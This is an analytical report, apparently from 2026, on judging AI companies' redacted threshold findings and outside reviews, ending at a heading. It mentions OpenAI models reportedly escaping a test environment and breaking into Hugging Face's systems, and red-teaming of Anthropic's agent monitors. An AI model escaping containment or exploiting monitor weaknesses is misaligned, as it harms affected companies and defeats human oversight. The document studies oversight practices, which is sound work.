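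Silence is a sign of weak evidence if companies lose little by publishing, readers can check what a company publishes, and readers know that it has evidence to show. But a company with trade secrets may lose a lot by publishing. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have strong evidence and 50 have weak evidence, and that 40 of those with strong evidence could not publish it without giving away valuable methods. Those 40 stay silent, and so do the 50 with weak evidence. The chance that a silent company has strong evidence is then 40 in 90, or 44%, compared with 50% at the start. Silence lowers the estimate only slightly, which is fair to the 40 companies with real secrets but also makes it easy for the other 50 to hide that their evidence is weak.

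Withholding anything that the reason for secrecy does not cover is still suspicious. The White House's reasons for hiding its hacking benchmark, for instance, do not obviously cover the whole framework. A company with strong evidence can also let a reviewer read it under a nondisclosure agreement, which risks less than publishing it. If the company refuses even that, its refusal is a much stronger reason to doubt its claim than a refusal to publish.

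A company's silence about classified test results is not evidence that they were good or bad, since the law forbids the company to publish them either way. Any suspicion should fall on the government, which could declassify the results.

### Who gains from which answer

A company usually gains by declaring that its models have not crossed a threshold, because it avoids expensive safeguards and can release its next model without much argument. But it may also gain by declaring that they have, since models that can do AI research are likely to impress investors and customers. How much a listener should believe either declaration depends on which motive is stronger.

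Suppose the listener again starts at 20%, and the company has to declare one way or the other. If the company mainly fears the cost of precautions, it might admit a real crossing only 40% of the time and announce a false one only 5% of the time. Hearing "crossed" should then raise the listener's estimate to 67%, while "not crossed" should lower it only to about 14%, because a company with this motive would often deny a real crossing.

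Now suppose the company benefits from hype and announces a crossing in 20% of the cases where there has been none. If everything else stays the same, hearing "crossed" raises the listener's estimate to only 33%. The listener has half as much reason to believe the announcement, even if the wording is the same.

Claims against interest deserve more weight, provided they really are against interest. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like an admission and brings obligations, but it is also good advertising. Anthropic's concession in February that it was getting harder to rule out a threshold crossing is a better example, since it weakened the company's own safety argument and had no obvious commercial use. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold also deserves some extra weight, because METR needs developers to keep giving it access, but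 not too much, because alarming findings can also bring attention to a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

A government might declare that a threshold has been crossed to justify emergency powers or take control of a company's models. It might also deny a real crossing to avoid alarming the public, or to stop a rival state from learning how far its companies have got. The politics at the time help show which motive is stronger. If an administration has promised to leave AI companies alone, a declaration that forces it to intervene is awkward to make, so it deserves more belief than the same declaration from an administration that had already drafted emergency legislation.

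The declarer's later actions also help show whether the claim is credible. A company that announces it has crossed a threshold and then gives up revenue by delaying a release is more believable than one that makes the announcement a week before raising money and changes nothing else.

### How people respond to secrecy in experiments

Real listeners do not always reason this way. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people think more highly of information because it is secret. In the first, described in *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and recommended whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They received one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician. Some participants were told that the unfavourable facts were classified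 and the favourable ones public, while others were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable facts were secret.

In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Only one carried a stamp showing it had once been secret. Students rated the quality of the council's paper at an average of 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports overall averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information.

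In the remaining experiment, participants read a 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' report that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely. This last result matters most for declarations because it suggests that secrecy can improve people's opinion of the decision as well as the document.

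These effects are modest, and the samples with published sizes are small. The preference for secret documents may also be partly rational. Several readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they do not expect the public to read their work. That reasoning would not apply to a declaration, which a company or government writes for the public. Another reader noted that the researchers had deliberately chosen obscure topics, assuming people would already have opinions about familiar ones. Many people already have opinions about AI companies, so the findings may not apply to those companies' declarations.

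A bigger difference is that participants in these experiments could read the supposedly secret material, whereas people who hear a declaration on withheld evidence cannot. An experiment with visible gaps in the documents produced nearly the opposite result. Dartmouth (2016) reported two experiments, each with about 2,500 Americans, on the crash of TWA Flight 800, which some people blame on a Navy missile. Some participants read three documents supporting the official explanation. For part of this group, the researchers added black marks that made the text look redacted, although they had withheld nothing. Conspiracy beliefs were more common among people who saw the marks.

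The two sets of results can both be right, because a stamp marking a document as formerly secret suggests to readers that they are getting something valuable, while a blacked-out passage reminds them that someone is withholding information. A declaration based on withheld evidence probably has some of both effects, and the balance may depend on how obvious the gaps are.

Cyberattacks offer a closer parallel to AI findings, because a government that blames another state for an attack often keeps much of its evidence secret. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, ran two survey experiments on how Americans judge such accusations. Supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to evaluations from independent experts than to those from the intelligence community. This suggests that people don't simply assume secret information is better, and it gives some reason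 to hope that independent reviewers can make a declaration on AI more believable.

Leal and Musgrave also found that people's answers could depend on what would follow from them. When the survey linked blame for an attack to retaliation, Democrats appeared to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by President Trump. People polled about a declaration on AI research might similarly reject it because they dislike the planned response, even if they believe the finding.

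According to *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, when people are unsure who carried out a cyberattack, they fall back on their political views of the suspected country, so they give allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals. Similarly, people might believe a vague declaration about research automation if they already trust the company and dismiss it if they don't.

Outside evidence can partly counteract this. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, found in survey experiments that commercial satellite images shifted public opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of government information depending on what they showed. AI has no exact equivalent because a research speed-up can't be photographed, but public benchmark scores and estimates of a company's computing power could play a similar role.

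Unnamed officials can be persuasive too. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, in which messages from anonymous bureaucrats raised more support for covert action than messages with a name attached. The anonymous messages worked because people inferred that the action would succeed, and the effect did not depend on party. Under the logic of cheap talk, these messages should have been less persuasive, because an official nobody can identify has little to lose by being wrong.

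## Redacted reports and public summaries

A redacted report lets a company or government publish its argument while withholding part of the evidence. How far readers can trust the published part depends on who chose the redactions, on what grounds, and whether anyone independent has read the full text.

### How Anthropic redacts its reports

Anthropic's practice began with a pilot in October 2025, a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work at the company or elsewhere. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The second ground requires weighing commercial harm against public benefit, and in the pilot Anthropic made that judgment itself, though it was the company that would suffer the harm.

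Anthropic showed everything it had removed from its sabotage risk report to METR, to its own technical employees, and to an internal team that stress-tests its claims about alignment. It asked METR and the internal team whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) described the removals as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one model generation differs from the next, and how far some internal research had progressed.

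Anthropic marked each removal where it occurred in the text, and METR confirmed this. The marks show readers which claims have redacted support. METR's confirmation also assures them that nothing was removed from the unmarked pages, which they could not have checked themselves.

Redaction marks cover only material that was originally in the document. Anthropic also gave METR papers on how it had ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the autonomy threshold the company used at the time. The public report mentions these papers but does not include them, so a reader counting the redactions would have missed them, even though they were the evidence most relevant to research automation.

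The February 2026 sabotage risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave its grounds in almost the same words. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen five passages that were missing from the public version of an earlier report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) turned the practice of redacting risk reports into rules. In-house experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. The policy does not specify who chooses the redactions. It lists four grounds for them: legal obligations (including national security restrictions and contracts with other companies), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic can add other grounds. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims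 to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full report, and all staff with regular internal clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. This makes it harder for the company to publish a version that many insiders know is misleading. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But they work for the company and can't simply publish the redacted passages.

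Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its research automation threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. This rule leaves a large gap, because it does not require a review when Anthropic relies on redacted evidence to conclude that its models have not crossed the threshold, which is the conclusion a company would usually prefer.

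The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can close this gap by requesting a review, but it had not done so when the August 2026 report came out.

Redaction marks vary in how much they reveal. The contents page of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists an item called "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it was about. The August report lists ten measures that protect the company's model weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic removed caveats on six of them without saying which. A reader therefore has to treat each measure as having a 60% chance of a hidden weakness. Naming the six might have helped a thief, but without the names the list gives little assurance about any particular measure.

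Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, partly because a future model that read about them in its training data might exploit them. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August report, notes that when Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name the withheld ones. Keeping such details from future models is a good public safety reason for redaction, and it will probably become more common as companies give models more of their research to do.

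### The incident missing from the August report

One of Anthropic's removals in August was its entire account of an incident that bore on the alignment of its models. Readers know the incident mattered because Anthropic published Claude's review of the draft, which criticised the cut.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that it could check a draft section for misstatements, gaps and excessive redactions. The review took 24 minutes. The model called the section candid and largely faithful, but rated an incident missing from it among the most informative about model alignment. It wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of the incident.

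Claude also objected that one part of the draft was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing these two in more detail. But it left the incident out of the published report.

Claude began by noting a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A model that Anthropic trained might well go easy on Anthropic, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the criticism. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the incident was as informative as Claude thought, or whether a less specific account would have protected what Anthropic wanted to protect.

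The incident concerned alignment, and there is no sign that it affected the finding on research automation. But because the account of it was removed completely, readers cannot tell how it compares with the failures that Anthropic did publish. A general description could have covered what kind of thing the model did, whether it got past a safeguard, whether anyone was harmed and how staff found out.

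thezvi was otherwise impressed by how many embarrassing failures Anthropic had disclosed, but worried about this point, because Anthropic called them only a "representative sample". A sample can be representative of the usual failures and still leave out the worst one.

### Materiality statements

Readers cannot tell from a redaction mark whether it hides a supplier's name or a fact that would overturn the conclusion. In a materiality statement, someone who has read the full text tells them whether the removed passages matter to the conclusion.

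METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had removed information that was "important to our conclusions". If METR had thought an unexplained removal was important, it could have qualified this statement, much as an auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts.

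METR acknowledges that its statement has limits. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR neither marked these removals nor qualified its statement. METR also says it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. A company could have left the project before approving any disclosures, and the published report would not have mentioned it.

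A materiality statement also applies only to the conclusion the reviewer examined. METR's report was about whether AI agents could start running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. A figure on how a company divides its chips might matter little to that question but a great deal to whether automation has doubled the pace of research. Someone who wants to know about research automation needs a separate materiality statement about that question.

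Anthropic's policy asks reviewers whether any redaction is material to their *disagreements* with the report. If a reviewer agrees with a finding only because of one redacted number, the literal answer is no, even though the number is crucial to the reviewer's conclusion. It would be better to ask whether the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion from the public version alone.

In the 2025 pilot, METR answered the broader question, although Anthropic had asked it only the narrow one. The only redactions METR found material to its assessment were an estimate of the increase in effective compute for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these secret but recommended that it summarise them. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had given METR such an estimate, but not the figure itself. They could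 at least see what kind of evidence supported the claim and who had checked it.

### What state laws allow

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets AI developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. They may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what it protects. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

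Officials do not automatically receive the full text. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so officials see something the public does not, but the company still writes the summary. The five-year rule mainly helps later, if the attorney general investigates and wants to compare the public document with the original.

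New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025, in its first version of the RAISE Act. It would have required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have read it on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's law. The final act largely follows California's approach to redaction.

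SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This could cover a misleading summary as well as an improper redaction. But the law defines catastrophic risk by particular harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction. A statement that research has sped up less than twofold might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, even if it were misleading. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents, so the redactions in its risk reports mainly follow its own policy.

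### How a summary can lose the doubts

A company can publish a summary that states its conclusion but leaves out how unsure its experts were, which can mislead readers even if nothing is redacted. Anthropic's public wording about its speed-up had some of this effect. Readers are less likely to notice this kind of omission than a redaction, because the text looks complete.

The best-documented example is a pair of American documents on Iraq's weapons programmes from October 2002. The intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which gave their agreed judgement, and a few days later the government published an unclassified white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

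| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | The agencies had "little specific information" on the stockpile, but thought Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of agents and possibly 500 | Iraq probably had a few hundred metric tons |
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Small drones | Probably intended to deliver biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagreed and thought their main role was reconnaissance | "Most analysts" believed they were probably intended to deliver biological agents |
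| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium; the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not | Most specialists thought they were for enriching uranium, but "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons |
| Delivering biological agents | By bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, with the words "including potentially against the US Homeland" added |

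Deleting "we judge" presents an opinion as a fact, even though it looks like an ordinary edit to make the sentence shorter and more direct. Dropping the remark about the stockpile did more damage, because readers of the white paper saw a rough tonnage and the word "probably", and could reasonably have assumed that the agencies had good evidence for the figure.

The white paper revealed that specialists disagreed about the tubes, but it did not name their agencies. The committee pointed out that the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts in both disputes, the Energy Department on uranium centrifuges and Air Force intelligence on drones. Readers who saw only "some believe" could not know that. They would naturally side with the majority, although the names might have led them to side with the minority.

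The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The white paper came out about a week before Congress voted to authorise the war, and four months before Secretary of State Colin Powell took the case to the UN Security Council.

Secrecy does not explain most of these changes. Saying that the agencies had little specific information would not have exposed a spy or a satellite. The government also declassified many of the estimate's key judgements in July 2003, including the State Department's dissent, so it could evidently publish them without serious harm.

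If every caveat had been restored, readers would have known that the case was weaker than it looked, and they could have asked why centrifuge experts did not believe the tubes were for centrifuges. The white paper would still have been wrong, because the estimate itself was wrong about the weapons.

Redaction rules do little to prevent this second failure. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every removal, but that doesn't cover a reassuring sentence that someone originally wrote for the public version. The rules also don't catch plain mistakes in the visible text, such as the misreported staff survey in Anthropic's February report. A reviewer with access to the full document can catch both problems by comparing each sentence of the public finding with the private passage behind it. If the private passage gives a range, a dissent or a weakness in the evidence, the public sentence should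 reflect it.

### What a redacted finding could still state

A company could publish a finding on research automation that includes its doubts without revealing its secrets. The definition of the threshold is usually public already. A range for the pace of research reveals little about how the company achieved that pace, and METR has published such a range for Anthropic. The company can describe the best evidence against its finding in general terms and report how many of its own assessors disagreed. It can also state how many redactions it made, give the grounds for each group of them, and publish a hash commitment to the full text so that nobody can quietly rewrite it later. The specimen below shows how this might read.

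> *The company, reviewer and figures in this specimen are fictional.* Northgate AI finds that its models have not crossed its research automation threshold. Crossing it would mean that AI progress at the company is moving at twice its 2023–24 pace, largely because of automation. Our best estimate is 1.7 times that pace, and anything from 1.3 to 2.2 is plausible, so we may already have crossed the threshold. The strongest evidence against our finding is an internal test on which our newest models improved 2.1 times as fast as earlier ones. We gave it less weight because it covers only short coding tasks. Two of our nine assessors disagreed with that decision and think we have crossed the threshold. We removed eleven passages, about four pages in total, and marked each one in the text. For commercial reasons, we withheld eight passages on training methods and two on how we divide our computing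 power. We withheld one on a weakness in our monitoring for public safety. We did not remove any estimate of the pace of progress or any dissent. The Harrow Institute read the full report and wrote the following statement, which we had no power to edit: "We agree that Northgate is close to the threshold and has probably not crossed it. The two passages on computing power affected our conclusion by persuading us that extra chips explain less than a third of the speed-up. Readers of the public version cannot check this. The other nine passages did not affect our conclusion."

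## Reviewers who may see the evidence

A redacted finding is easier to believe when someone outside the company has read the full version and will say publicly what they think of it. This person, called a cleared reviewer, sees the withheld evidence under a nondisclosure agreement or, for state secrets, a security clearance. The best-documented case in AI research is METR's review of the finding Anthropic published in February 2026 about its model Claude Opus 4.6.

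### A finding that rested on sixteen people

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that there was a very low risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any of them. The model had saturated most of the company's tests, so few were left to support this argument. According to METR, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

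The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to ask what they had meant, and concluded that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

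In fact, one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The correction is small, but readers of the public report could not have made it, because it relied on Anthropic's private correspondence with METR.

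METR expected Anthropic to fix the sentence, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the expected changes. It published both and recommends the original to readers. This is good practice, because a company that can quietly correct a mistake before the review appears will look more careful than it was.

The follow-up messages could also move the result in only one direction, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question too. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also worried about the survey's wording. Staff learned from the title and opening line that their answers would help rule a stricter level of safeguards in or out, and in the key table they were asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

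METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, because of its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' work. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that people who use these tools every day can badly misjudge them. But the developers overestimated how much the AI helped, so the trial gives no reason to think Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

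### Why "under 50%" cannot show a very low risk

All fifteen people would choose the lowest answer whether they each thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher was 1% or 40%. The survey result is equally likely in both cases, so under Bayes' rule it should not change a reader's odds between them. The result is only evidence against the idea that most of the staff thought replacement was more likely than not.

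Having fifteen answers does not help much, because the staff were all estimating the chance of the same event. If one forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and fourteen colleagues agree, the forecast is still 40%. Multiplying one half by itself fifteen times would be a mistake, because the result, about 1 in 33,000, is the chance of fifteen separate coins all landing heads.

The three-month window adds to the problem. A company could repeat the survey every quarter and truthfully report four unanimous results of "under 50%", even if the chance of crossing the threshold was 40% each quarter. If the quarters were independent, the chance of at least one crossing during the year would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%.

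Anthropic could reply that replacing a junior researcher is not a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe by this route is the chance of replacement multiplied by the chance that replacement leads to catastrophe. If the second chance were 1 in 100, a 40% chance of replacement would mean a risk of 1 in 250, and a 1% chance would mean 1 in 10,000. Someone might call the first risk alarming and the second very low, and nobody can tell from the survey which is right. In any case, Anthropic argued that the model lacked the ability, so the evidence about ability had to be strong.

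METR pointed out another route to danger, which the survey did not cover. AI might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously before AI had fully replaced the researchers.

METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral language, and either adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted evidence that did not depend on opinion, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

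### Agreeing with a finding but not its evidence

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

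A company could truthfully summarise such a review as "an independent evaluator agreed with us" and still mislead readers about its evidence. METR made this harder by separately rating, for each claim, the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed with Anthropic's central claim about the model's ability but found significant issues with the reasoning. It was uncertain about the next step, which was to conclude that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research.

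METR could use months of public experience with Opus 4.6 only because its review came so late. Anthropic released the model on February 5. METR began its official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a draft on April 14 and published on May 8. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR therefore did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in the meantime.

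This matters more for research automation than for most risks. A company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, and during that time no outside users can report what the model can do. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have to rely much more on the company's evidence, which METR found inadequate in this case.

### How a veto changes what silence means

METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. A small team could read the private material and discuss it with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, but removed nothing. METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication, which it did not use. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions.

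If a company can veto reviews, it is hard to tell why a review hasn't appeared. Suppose that out of 100 reviews, ten stall for ordinary reasons such as lack of staff. Of the other 90, 60 support the company and 30 criticise it. If the company blocks 20 of the critical ones, 30 reviews are missing in total, and readers will find it hard to tell which were blocked and which stalled.

| Outcome | Without a veto | With a veto |
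|---|---|---|
| Supportive review published | 60 | 60 |
| Critical review published | 30 | 10 |
| Nothing published because the review stalled | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing published because the company blocked it | 0 | 20 |

If reviews can be vetoed, there is a two in three chance that an unpublished review was critical and was vetoed, whereas without a veto a review goes unpublished only because it stalled. The veto also makes the published reviews misleading as a group, because it reduces the share that are critical from a third to a seventh.

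This calculation assumes that outsiders know a review has begun. If they don't, they can't distinguish the 30 silent reviews from unreviewed models. With 900 unreviewed models, only about 2% of silent cases would involve a blocked criticism, and nobody would have reason to suspect any particular company. Anthropic let METR say throughout that it was reviewing the February report, which made the veto less harmful. In METR's pilot with four companies, no company had a general veto, but a company's right to leave unannounced could hide criticism in much the same way.

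A critical review deserves extra credit if the company could have blocked it. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed a review that rejected it. A veto can also influence a review without being used, since a reviewer may soften criticism to make sure the review is published. There is no sign that METR did this.

### Reviewers inside the company

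Embedded assessors have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, much as employees do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper mainly from the research organisation GovAI, describes the early trials. In March 2026, an employee of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

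The OpenAI visit showed that assessors can be on site and still lack full access. The assessors there could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models.

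| Arrangement | Access | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February finding | Selected documents and answers to questions | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each assessor | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI can request delays |
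| GovAI's proposal | The same as staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Narrow redactions; the assessor says whether they matter |

Removing the veto is an improvement, but a company can still redact most of a reviewer's argument. METR's eleven-week assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, which ended two weeks after the October announcement, is an example. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

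Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White (2026) acknowledged this in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter refusing a House of Commons committee's request for the full text. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy, which would in effect make the committee another cleared reviewer.

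OpenAI's right to request delays could matter a great deal if research is speeding up. If research moves twice as fast, a three-month delay covers as much progress as six months did before. A review might be accurate about the models assessors examined but be published after the company had crossed the threshold with newer ones. This is less serious if assessors can refuse a request or tell the public that a delay is under way.

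Charnock and colleagues' GovAI paper aims to make review regular and hard to ignore. It calls for continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Each report would cover the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. A named senior employee would have to respond, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

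If a serious problem remained unresolved, the assessor would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, particularly serious cases could go to a government body when other mechanisms had failed. Escalation is especially useful when the evidence is secret, because an assessor who cannot publish the reason for an alarm can still explain it to somebody with the power to act.

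However, the paper's minimum scope leaves out the pace of research. It covers the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what they can do, and whether models are aligned, though the paper says that assessments should eventually extend further. An assessor could therefore have excellent access and report no serious problems without ever examining whether the company had crossed a research automation threshold.

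### The Vela flash

States have used cleared reviewers for much longer than AI companies have. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear tests. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa.

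President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked a panel of scientists to examine the evidence, including classified data. Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, chaired the panel, and its members included the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way the panel did not expect from a nuclear test, and the panel found no persuasive evidence of a test from other sources, such as fallout. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight.

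Many government specialists disagreed. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought a nuclear test was more likely, and the Naval Research Laboratory believed that underwater sound recordings supported this. The recordings did not convince the panel. In February 1980, while the panel was still working, Carter wrote in his diary that government scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon. He published the entry thirty years later.

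The two groups had plenty of expertise and much the same satellite data, so they disagreed mainly about how to weigh the evidence. Someone impressed by the satellites' perfect record would need a very strange signal before blaming a meteoroid, while someone who focused on the mismatch between the sensors would want independent confirmation before blaming Israel. Later work has strengthened the case for a nuclear test. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that the underwater sounds and the radioactive iodine found in Australian sheep soon after the flash both fitted a nuclear explosion.

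The White House published a version of the panel's report in 1980 while the main opposing studies stayed classified, so the public got an official answer from eminent scientists and learned of the dissent mostly through leaks. If the administration had confirmed an Israeli or South African test, it would have had to respond during an election year. There is no proof that this influenced the scientists, but the government chose both the panel and which conclusions to release. It could have disclosed its intelligence analysts' disagreement without revealing anything about the satellite.

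A government that asks a cleared panel about research automation could face the same temptation. If the panel says a model has not crossed the threshold but the intelligence agencies think it has, publishing only the panel's report would make the question look settled.

### Special advocates

British courts and tribunals use another kind of cleared reviewer when the government relies on secret evidence against someone, for instance to deport them as a threat to national security. The person and their own lawyers must leave while the court considers the secret material. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, stays to challenge the evidence on the person's behalf. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the earlier procedure.

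Before special advocates see the secret evidence, they can speak freely to the person. Afterwards, they generally need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person, and the government can object. The person may still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter.

This can make a false allegation very hard to answer. Suppose an informant claims that the person met a terrorist in Leeds on a certain day, but the person was in hospital in Cardiff. The advocate can look for contradictions in the informant's account but cannot ask the person where they were. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restrict people without a criminal trial, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions.

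Special advocates have still caught serious errors. In 2006, one who was acting in two separate cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. The discovery depended on luck, because no other outsider could compare the secret files. When the government proposed in 2011 to use closed hearings more widely, most serving special advocates publicly called them inherently unfair.

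Like a special advocate, METR could discuss the withheld evidence only with the side that held it. It could question Anthropic's staff but could not show the evidence to an outside statistician or a sceptical researcher at another company. A reviewer could partly get around this by collecting questions from critics before seeing the evidence, then listing them in the published review and stating which ones the withheld evidence had answered.

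### What makes a reviewer's word informative

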